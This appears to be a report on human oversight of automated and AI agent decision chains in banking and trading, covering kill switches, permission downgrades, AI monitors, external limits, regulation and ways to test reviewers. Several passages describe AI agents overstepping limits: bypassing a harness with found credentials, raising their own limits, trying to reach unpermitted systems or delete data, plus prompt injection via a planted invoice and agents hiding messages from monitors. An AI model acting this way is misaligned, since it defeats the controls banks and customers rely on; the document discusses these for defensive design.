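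A firm can reduce this problem by blocking only the orders that add to its risk. But the software must then identify which orders reduce the risk, and that software may have failed. Staff therefore need another way to close positions, such as a separate system or a broker they can phone.

The switch also has to work when the main system fails. If staff can stop an algorithm only from its own control screen, a crash may disable both. A safer switch might run on a separate system and remove the algorithm's credentials or cut its connection. Orders already waiting at the exchange can still trade after the connection drops, so the firm must arrange for the exchange to cancel them too. The Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket, although neither regulator explains why.

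Staff may hesitate to use a stop switch even if it works. The invented bank in section four lost €20,000 a minute to a faulty update, or €1.2 million in an hour. Suppose an hour's pause would delay 10,000 honest payments at a cost of €2 each, or €20,000. If the pause would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is at least 1 in 60. But a manager who follows this rule may be wrong as often as 59 times out of 60, and each false alarm will give 10,000 customers reason to complain.

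The manager will probably wait for more evidence unless the bank has agreed in advance that a false alarm is acceptable. The bank could write down which signs justify a pause and judge managers by whether they followed those instructions. It could also let software start the pause and leave the manager to decide when to end it. There is little evidence on how often reluctance delays a stop. At Citigroup, the covering desk's problem was not realising that the orders were the firm's own, rather than fear of stopping them.

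### Taking permissions away in steps

A bank does not have to choose between leaving an AI agent alone and shutting it down. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends giving agents only the access they need and changing their permissions in real time as their behaviour changes, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The invented bank could use four levels for an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts:

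1. The agent closes small alerts immediately.
2. The bank holds each closure for a day while analysts check a sample.
3. The agent recommends a disposition, and an analyst decides.
4. The agent has no access to alerts.

The bank also needs a trigger for moving the agent down a level. Analysts might check 50 random closures a day and move the agent down if they find at least three mistakes. If the agent is normally wrong in 1% of cases, this would happen by chance on about one day in 70. If a bad update raised the error rate to 10%, the check would catch it on the first day about 89% of the time, assuming that the analysts noticed every mistake. If the rate rose to only 5%, the chance of catching it on the first day would be 46%.

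Software can apply the downgrade, but a person should decide when to restore the agent's permissions. Otherwise the agent could regain them after a lucky day, even though the fault remains.

Moving an agent down also creates work. An agent that closes 250 alerts an hour handles 6,000 a day. If the bank moves it to level three, those alerts go to 20 analysts who can review 1,000 a day between them, so the backlog grows by 5,000 a day. The bank should decide beforehand which alerts can wait and where it can find more staff. Without a plan, managers will be under pressure to restore the agent before anyone has found the fault.

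### Using one AI system to monitor another

The Board's draft says people cannot watch every step as the use of agents grows. An agent may take hundreds of steps and make a mistake at any of them, so the draft suggests that another AI agent may sometimes have to help monitor it. The Asian Banker reports that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has found some of its members experimenting with a similar idea, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge".

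A monitor can review far more than an analyst, but its false alarms can use up the time it saves. If it reviews 6,000 closures a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts get 60 extra cases, or almost ten hours' work. If it checks 100 steps in each case, a false alarm rate of only 0.1% across the 600,000 checks would produce 600 alerts, enough to occupy 12 analysts all day. The bank could limit the monitor to the steps that matter most, such as the search for the six depositors.

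The more serious problem is that the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the importer uploads an invoice containing the false statement that the bank has already verified the depositors. The agent treats this as true and recommends releasing the €48,000. A monitor built on the same model reads the same invoice and also recommends the release. This second approval gives the bank no new evidence. The language models in Chaughule and colleagues' Bitcoin audit similarly repeated an earlier model's score.

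Using another company's model might help if the first model has an unusual weakness, but both could still accept the invoice as genuine. The monitor needs different evidence, such as the bank's own record of whether anyone verified the depositors. This check may not need AI, because a fixed rule can look up that record.

Several agents are harder to monitor than one. Possible failures listed by Reid and colleagues include agents hiding messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and communication gradually becoming unreadable to people. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages could miss both, but a limit on payments would work even if nobody understood the messages.

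A monitor can be wrong, so letting it pause an action is safer than letting it approve one that a limit has blocked. Approving an action by mistake removes the limit's protection, whereas a mistaken pause causes delay and may harm an honest customer.

### Keeping limits outside the agent

A bank can instruct an agent never to send more than €5,000, but this is a weak limit. Reid and colleagues note that language models can lose track of a task in long contexts and respond differently to small changes in wording. An attacker may also hide new instructions in a document that the agent reads (prompt injection).

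The bank could instead put the limit in the software around the model. The model produces text, and this software, often called a harness, turns the text into actions such as opening a file or ordering a payment. The harness can reject any payment above €5,000 whatever the model writes. But it can only check payments that pass through it. If the agent can run its own code and find a password for the payment system, it may be able to send money without going through the harness.

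The limit is therefore strongest in the payment system itself, which checks every payment from the agent's account. The agent should not have credentials to change the limit or use another account. For agents that handle customers' money, the Board's draft recommends restricted access to payment systems and, above a threshold value, approval by one or two people, according to The Asian Banker.

An external limit can cap losses, but it cannot distinguish a legitimate €4,000 payment from a stolen one. If each agent may send €50,000 a day, ten agents with the same fault could lose €500,000 in one day. A combined daily limit of €100,000 would cap the loss at that amount, but it would also stop legitimate payments on a busy day.

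The people who run the agent should not be able to change its limits alone either. At Citigroup, the desk that raised the price threshold to 15% later missed the alerts. A second person from risk management could have asked how long the higher threshold needed to last. The same separation matters for agents that repair other systems. If an agent assigned to clear failed payments can change the settings, it might raise the limit to make the failures disappear, removing the control without anyone at the bank deciding to.

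## What do laws and supervisors require?

A bank can choose many of its own approval points and limits, but laws impose some of them. If a bank breaks a law, an authority can fine it and a customer may be able to sue. Supervisors, the authorities that examine financial firms, also publish guidance. Guidance is not binding by itself, but a firm with a weakness it warns about may also be breaking a law.

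| Duty | Main texts | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Let people challenge automated decisions | EU data protection law | Yes |
| Design credit-scoring AI so that people can oversee it | EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Block bad orders and monitor trading | US market access rule, EU rules on algorithmic trading | Yes |
| Test and govern models | US guidance of April 2026 | No |
| Control AI agents | Financial Stability Board practices, US examiners' framework | No, but general laws still apply |
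| Hold individual managers responsible | UK senior managers regime | Yes |

### When a customer can ask for a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it, or the customer explicitly agrees. If the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

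In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for banks to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign every refusal. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that its business customers made the decisions.

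The Court rejected that argument. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. A German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the Court also considered the score's effect serious. It therefore held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have received no explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

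Having a person at the end of a decision chain does not settle whether the decision is automated. Suppose a bank's loan officers review 1,000 applications with scores below the threshold. If they approve five, the score has in practice determined nearly all the outcomes. If they approve 300 after examining evidence that the score left out, the bank can argue that its officers decide. The Court set no percentage, so a bank between these extremes cannot be sure whether its decisions count as automated. It could gather better evidence by hiding the score on a sample of files and comparing the officers' decisions with those they make when they can see it.

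The SCHUFA judgment is harder to apply when several vendors supply scores. If a fraud score and a credit score would each have led to a refusal on its own, removing either one would not change the outcome, as in the Bitcoin audit's example of a judge and a rule that both flag a transaction. The SCHUFA case involved only one score, so it does not settle which vendor made the decision.

The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the furniture importer has no rights under Article 22. But from 10 July 2027, Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require "meaningful human intervention" when a bank uses automation to decide whether to accept or keep a customer. Customers, including companies like the importer, will be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious transaction report.

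That duty protects customers from having their accounts wrongly closed. It does not clearly require a person to check an agent's decision to dismiss an alert, although the chain misses criminals when such decisions are wrong. A bank could comply by having analysts review every account closure while an agent dismisses thousands of alerts alone.

### Explaining the decision that was actually made

A customer who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what caused it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

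Giving customers the algorithm's formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For example, a lender could tell applicants that it would have approved the loan if their record had not shown two missed payments. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

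The words "actually applied" create a problem for lenders that use a language model to write their explanations, because a fluent justification may describe a step that had no effect on the result, as in the RiskTagger system. The lender needs evidence from the stage that did affect the result, and a vendor may hold that evidence.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal or explain how to obtain them. The reasons must reflect factors the lender actually considered. However, the regulation does not give the applicant a right to a human reviewer.

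The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive goes further than Article 22 in one respect. Under national laws that apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for human intervention whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The intervention includes a clear explanation and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender covered by the directive therefore can't refuse a review on the grounds that an employee made the final decision.

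The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more cases than the original GDPR, provided that customers can object and reach a person. But the Act counts a decision as fully automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, so an employee who merely clicks "approve" would not change the decision's legal status.

### Designing credit scoring for oversight

The EU AI Act applies earlier in the process, when a company designs the system. Article 14 requires the developer of a "high-risk" AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the risk, a loan officer who uses such a system must be able to:

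- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves strangely;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the bank that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer or a minimum time for each case. A bank could therefore give a trained officer a well-designed screen and a working override button, but too little time to use them.

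The Act also does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch a particular share of mistakes. If loan officers missed half of the bad loans, as the analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study missed half of the fraud, that alone would not prove that the developer had broken Article 14.

Much depends on which systems count as high-risk. The Act's list includes AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. For the systems in this invented bank, the result would probably be:

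| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for a personal loan | Yes |
| Credit score for the furniture company | No, because the company is not a natural person |
| Credit check on the company's owner as guarantor | Probably yes |
| Fraud score for a card payment | No |
| Agent that sorts money-laundering alerts | Generally no |

The exception means that Article 14 does not cover many of the fastest and busiest chains in finance. One argument for the exception is that strict rules could slow defences against criminals. But a fraud system can also lock an honest customer out of an account, and that customer may need a human reviewer as much as a loan applicant does. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to the decision to lock the account.

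The boundary is less clear when one score serves two purposes. If a bank uses a fraud score only to stop the use of stolen identities, the exception should cover it. If the bank also uses the score to set honest applicants' credit limits, the score becomes part of a creditworthiness assessment, and relying on the exception would be risky. Banks also cannot generally avoid the law by dividing the work into small stages. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

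These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, an EU lender's duty to involve a person comes mainly from data protection and consumer credit law.

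Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 86 will also entitle someone seriously affected by a decision to an explanation of the AI system's role in it. The bank will have to describe how the model's output contributed to the final result, which suits a decision chain better than an explanation of the model alone.

### Blocking bad orders

Trading rules rely instead on automated controls because no person could approve every order. The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset limit on the customer's or firm's total exposure, appears wrong in price or size, or duplicates another order.

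The broker must generally keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot rely on a customer's software alone to check the orders. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight Capital broke this rule in 2012.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. The trader in charge and someone in an independent risk control function must both monitor trading in real time. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

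At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in the five seconds before an alert. The rule cannot ensure that someone understands the alert and has authority to act on it.

RTS 6 also lets staff release an order that a control has blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it. These conditions make a true block hard to override, but they do not help if a firm sets the limit too high or relies on soft warnings, and Citigroup did both.

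Both rules bind firms, and they apply whether the software follows fixed instructions or uses a new AI model. A broker that let an AI agent send orders would need the same controls as before. Neither rule specifies what the numerical limits should be, so firms set their own, and a regulator may examine them closely only after an incident.

### Model guidance that leaves out agents

Lenders and fraud teams have no equally precise rule for their models. In the United States, the main guidance since 2011 was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The other two are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

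SR 26-2 describes how a bank should test a model before use, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and monitor it as products or customers change. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. If a bank has to use a model before testing is complete, it should consider extra limits or closer monitoring.

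Banks should also assess the combined risk of their models, including how the models depend on each other and whether they share data or assumptions. This recommendation matters for decision chains because it addresses the shared blind spots that a separate test of each stage can miss. But the guidance covers only some of the stages. If the invented bank were a large US bank, its chain would divide like this:

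| Stage | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule on large transfers to new payees | Generally no |
| Statistical model that produces the score of 0.83 | Yes |
| Agent that investigates or closes the alert | No |
| Analyst who makes the final decision | No, though she is a user of the model |

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore follow it when testing the score but not when testing the agent that reads the score. Separate tests of the score and the agent could miss an error that arises between the two, unless the bank's own policy covers the whole chain.

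In supervisory statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to consider applying parts of their model controls to complex rules that strongly affect business decisions, even if those rules do not count as models. This is sensible because simple rules caused much of the trouble at TD Bank.

SR 26-2 also has limited force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of a model leads a bank to break a law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

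Under the new definition, many of TD Bank's monitoring scenarios would probably count as fixed rules rather than models. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on applying model guidance to money-laundering systems. Neither change would have protected the bank from prosecution, because the duty to monitor and report suspicious transactions comes from the Bank Secrecy Act.

SR 26-2 leaves the choice of controls for agents to a bank's own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, said the agencies would ask for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. In June they were still planning the request, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies do not appear to have issued the joint request by early November 2026.

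The FDIC did publish a separate request about its examinations of banks' IT. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the agency asks how examiners can tell unsafe use of technology from properly controlled experiments. That question also matters for agents, but the request covers IT examinations in general and does not replace the promised request on models.

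### What supervisors want from agents

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 by issuing a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its term for systems that include generative AI and agents already on the market. The framework covers activities such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and has one section on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls (OCC, 2026).

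National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes what examiners may consider. A bank should know what each system may do and which data it can access. It should consider human approval for consequential decisions, keep records that let staff reconstruct important actions, and be able to suspend a system or reverse any harm it causes. The framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not intend it as a compulsory self-assessment. Still, a bank that cannot answer questions based on it will probably have a harder examination.

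In October, Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), that the three US agencies were already asking banks how they limit, monitor and approve AI agents' actions. They also asked whether banks could trace an agent's decisions, keep people involved in important ones, and shut the system down. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

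These questions are a reasonable start, but a bank can answer many of them without showing that its controls work. If an examiner asks whether a person approves large payments, the bank can truthfully say yes even if that person approves one every ten seconds. The examiner would learn more by asking how many proposed payments the person changed and whether those changes were right.

US brokers have received similar advice from FINRA, the industry body that supervises them under the SEC. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take so many steps that staff struggle to trace a decision. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee the agent and how to record its actions. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's binding supervision rules apply whatever technology a broker uses.

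International guidance became firmer during 2026, though it remains voluntary, like Singapore's SAFR framework. The Financial Stability Board published its final practices on 15 October, dropping the June draft's idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees". The draft had already suggested that firms define which of an agent's actions need approval. According to CNA, the final text adds that more intensive oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the final report, likewise describes specific conditions based on each application's risks.

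A clear trigger for human approval leaves less to the agent's judgement. The instruction "ask a person about unusual payments" requires the agent to decide what is unusual. The invented bank could instead require approval for any payment above €5,000, any payment to a new foreign supplier, and any request to use a new tool. The importer's €48,000 transfer would meet the first two conditions, so it would need approval even if the agent rated it harmless.

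A case study in DIGIT's final report, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), shows why the triggers need enforcement outside the agent. During tests at a large life insurance company, people could manipulate agents into trying to access systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The tests do not show how often this happens in normal use.

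The European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Khaleej Times. One source said euro-area banks also had to map their use of AI, including at outside providers, and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some banks still had significant gaps.

The UK authorities intend to work with firms instead of introducing new requirements, according to the same report. In January 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority began the Mills Review to examine how AI could change retail finance and how regulators might need to respond. The review does not itself bind firms, so UK banks still have to work out how existing rules apply to agents.

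### Who is responsible when vendors supply the stages?

Suppose one company checks the importer's identity, another calculates its risk score, and a third supplies the agent that recommends holding its money. The bank's fraud team sets the threshold, and a different team handles complaints. If the hold is wrong, each company or team can blame a decision that another one made.

Financial law generally does not let banks pass their duties to vendors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps financial firms fully responsible for their legal duties when they use outside technology. RTS 6 does the same for algorithmic trading software. In the US, SR 26-2, which is non-binding guidance, recommends that banks test and monitor vendors' models even when they cannot see the code.

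A vendor can also have duties of its own. The SCHUFA judgment makes a credit agency responsible under data protection law when lenders draw strongly on its score. Under the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must design it for oversight, and the bank must provide capable people to oversee it. A bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring system can become the system's legal provider and take on the developer's duties too.

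Contracts have to make those duties practical. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends rights to information, access and audit, along with terms on data, continuity and ending the contract. It also advises firms to ask what human oversight a vendor provides when it releases a new version of a model. Otherwise, a bank may rely on tests of an old version after the agent's supplier has changed its model.

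The draft warns that a vendor's standard documents may describe how a model works in general without explaining how to connect it safely to a bank's other systems. The bank would therefore still need to test how the stages work together, even if all three companies provided complete documents.

The UK goes further by making individual managers answerable. Under the senior managers regime, regulators approve people for the most important roles, and each person has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager runs, the regulator can act against that manager, but it must show that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.

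Supervisors can hold a senior manager responsible for overseeing work done by vendors. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customer records to a new IT system, and problems with the move left many customers unable to use their accounts. TSB had outsourced much of the work to Sabis, a company in the same banking group, and Sabis relied on other suppliers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the outsourcing properly, including by checking whether Sabis was ready.

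The same reasoning applies to AI decision chains, although the system at TSB was not one. A senior manager who accepts a vendor's claim that its agent is safe, without asking how the vendor tested it, could face similar criticism. The regime does not make her liable for every mistake. If she arranged suitable tests, acted on the results and set sensible limits, a regulator might conclude that she had taken reasonable steps even though the agent later failed.

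What counts as reasonable is still uncertain for AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers. More precise guidance would help managers judge how much testing is enough, but it could also encourage them to do only a standard list of checks.

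The regime can also leave gaps inside the firm. The operations chief may be responsible for vendors, the risk chief for models, and the money-laundering reporting officer for suspicious activity reports. All three could do their jobs reasonably well while a change in screening sends triage twice as many alerts as it can handle. The rules require firms to map their managers' responsibilities, but not to make one manager responsible for each decision chain.

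A bank can add that role itself, as Aldridge and Krawciw recommend for fraud pipelines. The manager would need authority over the connections between stages, including the right to delay a vendor's update or reverse another team's threshold change. Otherwise, she would be responsible for failures she could not prevent.

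## How can a firm test whether its oversight works?

A manager who is responsible for a whole decision chain needs to know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change. It doesn't answer her question, because very different teams can have the same rate. Each of these invented teams changes 2% of 10,000 recommendations:

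| Team | Wrong recommendations | Corrected | Missed | Right recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, weak reviewers | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Poor system, reviewers who override at random | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 180 |

The rate combines three quantities:

override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers correct, and w is the share of right recommendations that they wrongly overturn. The bank sees only the total override rate. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, warns that almost no overrides may mean either an excellent system or too much reliance on it. A high rate is no more reassuring by itself, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends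 reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The absence of overrides is a useful warning sign, but only over many cases. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, an analyst who reviews 50 alerts in a day has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes.

Firms also have a legal reason to watch the rate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output. A bank would do better to measure c directly than to set a minimum override rate, which reviewers could meet by changing decisions at random, like the third team.

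### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a wrong recommendation that a tester puts among real ones to see whether a reviewer corrects it. The tester might copy the furniture importer's file and change the agent's summary to wrongly describe the six depositors as customers. She should also plant cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

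Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as a way to keep people attentive, but gives no figures on how well it works. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping", in which a firm gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

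Suppose the bank's 20 analysts correct 70 of 100 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 78%, so a result of 75% next quarter would not show that they had improved. With 400 seeded errors and the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 65% and 74%. Reviewing the 100 errors takes about 16 hours at the analysts' normal pace, which is manageable if the bank spreads them over a month.

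This test is too small for the bank to use it to rank its staff. Each analyst sees only five seeded errors, and someone who normally catches 70% of errors will catch two or fewer about one time in six. If all 20 analysts were that good, around three would still score that low by chance.

A firm can also combine the catch rate with its override figures to estimate how many real mistakes analysts missed. If analysts correctly overturned 140 real recommendations in the same month, and those were 70% of the system's mistakes, the system made about 200 mistakes and analysts missed about 60. Allowing for the uncertainty in the seeded test, the number missed is between about 40 and 90. This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to spot as seeded ones.

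A higher catch rate does not necessarily mean better judgement, since reviewers may simply have become readier to reject. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to language models that check recommendations, separates the two. It calls the ability to tell flawed work from sound work sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of right recommendations rejected)

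The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An analyst who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of right recommendations has a d′ of about 2.2, and so does one who catches 90% and wrongly rejects 19%. The second analyst is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but needs less evidence before she rejects one. In 1,000 recommendations of which 20 are wrong, she would catch four more errors than the first analyst and wrongly reject 137 more right recommendations. If training moves the team from the first analyst's rates to the second's, it has only made them more suspicious, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake.

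### Sampling the cases nobody reviewed

Seeded errors measure how reviewers handle the cases they receive. To find out what never reached them, a bank can have analysts investigate a random sample of the cases that the automated stages let through. This is called below-threshold sampling.

A clean sample can be falsely reassuring. If a bank checks 300 random transfers and finds nothing criminal, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 in a million. In the million-transfer example, 280 criminal transfers were among the 994,285 that never reached an investigator. A random sample of 300 of those transfers would have only an 8% chance of including a criminal one. For a 95% chance, the bank would need to check about 10,600, which would take 5,300 hours at half an hour each.

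The bank can save time by sampling more heavily where it expects to find crime. It might investigate one in 20 of the transfers that scored just below the threshold and one in 2,000 of the rest. Each criminal transfer found in the first group represents about 20, and each one found in the second represents about 2,000. The estimate for the second group is very rough, but if the bank dropped that group, it could not discover crimes that its model scores as harmless.

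U.S. Bank ran a test of this kind from 2007 until April 2012. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), its monitoring software ranked accounts by risk and produced a fixed number of alerts each month, a setting the vendor had recommended. A high-scoring account could therefore escape review because others had scored higher. Investigators tested the alert limits by examining a sample of cases just below them.

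In November 2011, staff calculated that an average of 50% of the transactions in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank kept its limits and stopped the testing, largely because more alerts would have required more staff. It had about 30 investigators at the time. A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that the bank's alert limits had hidden.

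The sample came from just below the limits, so the 50% figure does not mean that half of all unreviewed transactions were suspicious. A report also records a suspicion, not a proven crime. Even so, the figure was strong evidence that the limits were too strict. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank and later a $450,000 penalty on its former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine.

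The test worked, but the people who would have had to pay for more investigators were able to end it. A bank can reduce this risk by having an independent team run the test and deciding beforehand what result will change the threshold. The ICO similarly expects a written plan that states the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and a report to senior management. The testers should deliver that report themselves, because managers may remove findings from it. At U.S. Bank, the chief compliance officer removed references to the alert limits from a draft presentation for the chief executive.

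A bank needs both tests to work out how many errors escape the whole chain. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) aims to limit the share of an AI system's errors that nobody audits, and treats every audited error as corrected. Under that assumption, if 80% of errors reach a reviewer, 20% escape. But if the reviewer catches only 70% of those, the chain corrects 56% of all errors and 44% escape.

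### Judging before seeing the answer

In a blind review, an analyst records her decision before she sees the system's output, then decides again after seeing it. The bank can compare the two decisions to see how much the system influences her and whether she changes her mind for good reasons.

Suppose an analyst decides whether to close or investigate each of 200 alerts before seeing the system's answers, and she and the system disagree on 30. Later evidence shows that the system was right on 18 of the 30 and wrong on 12. After seeing its answers, she switches to them in 15 of the 18 cases and in 10 of the 12. She switches 83% of the time whether the system is right or wrong, so she is deferring to it without distinguishing good advice from bad.

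The reviewer was right in 12 of the 30 cases on her own and in 17 after seeing the system's output, but the bank would have got 18 right by always following the system. A manager who compared only her decisions before and after would conclude that the combination worked well, even though her review of these alerts took extra time and was no more accurate than the system alone.

Thirty disagreements are too few to judge one analyst reliably, so the bank would need to combine results from the team or run the test for longer. It should choose the alerts at random, since analysts who pick their own may choose easy ones. It must also hide the score from any agent that prepares the file.

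For instant payments, the bank can run the test on copies of old cases. An analyst who knows that one click will reveal the system's output may record a careless first opinion, so the bank should also give some cases to a second analyst who never sees the output.

### Timing a stop

A response drill tests whether staff can halt a system that has gone wrong. The tester introduces a fault into a copy of the system, or into a small part of the live one that handles only test accounts, and records the time of each step. For the invented bank's payment system, the record might look like this:

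| Minutes after the fault begins | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | An analyst notices repeated payments to one new account |
| 9 | She reaches the duty manager |
| 15 | The manager decides to pause payments |
| 16 | An engineer activates the kill switch |
| 22 | The last faulty payment leaves a queue that the switch did not control |

The drill has to continue until the harmful actions end. If it ended when the engineer activated the switch, the bank would report a response time of 16 minutes. At €20,000 a minute, the loss by then would be €320,000, but the total loss would be €440,000.

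The bank can also use the separate times to see which steps to shorten. It should repeat the drill at night and at weekends, when fewer people are available. Even after ten successful drills, the failure rate could be about one in four, so a bank should not treat one good result as proof.

The exercise also needs to cover what happens after the system stops, because customers still need to make payments. The ICO suggests a fallback such as manual processing, used for an agreed period while developers fix the fault. The drill can measure how many payments staff process by hand in that period and how long the queue gets.

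### When a test gives the wrong answer

Analysts may recognise the test cases. Suppose they spot 40 of the 100 seeded errors as tests and correct all of them, but correct only 30 of the other 60. The bank would report a catch rate of 70%, although its analysts catch only half of the errors they believe are real. Testers can make recognition harder by building cases from real files, updating the dates and varying when the cases arrive. Afterwards they can ask analysts to guess which cases were tests. Staff should know that the bank runs these tests, but not when.

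Seeded errors can also differ from the mistakes the system makes. If 50 are wrong country codes and 50 are missing searches, analysts might catch 48 of the first kind and 22 of the second, for the same total of 70. If most of the agent's real mistakes are missing searches, the 44% catch rate for that kind is more relevant than the overall rate. The bank should base its seeded errors on past incidents, successful appeals and the misses found by sampling, and report results for each kind separately. It also needs new seeded errors whenever the agent changes.

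Real cases often have no confirmed answer to score reviewers against, and expert judgment is an imperfect substitute. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions from a hospital experiment with clinical AI. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was only 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable.

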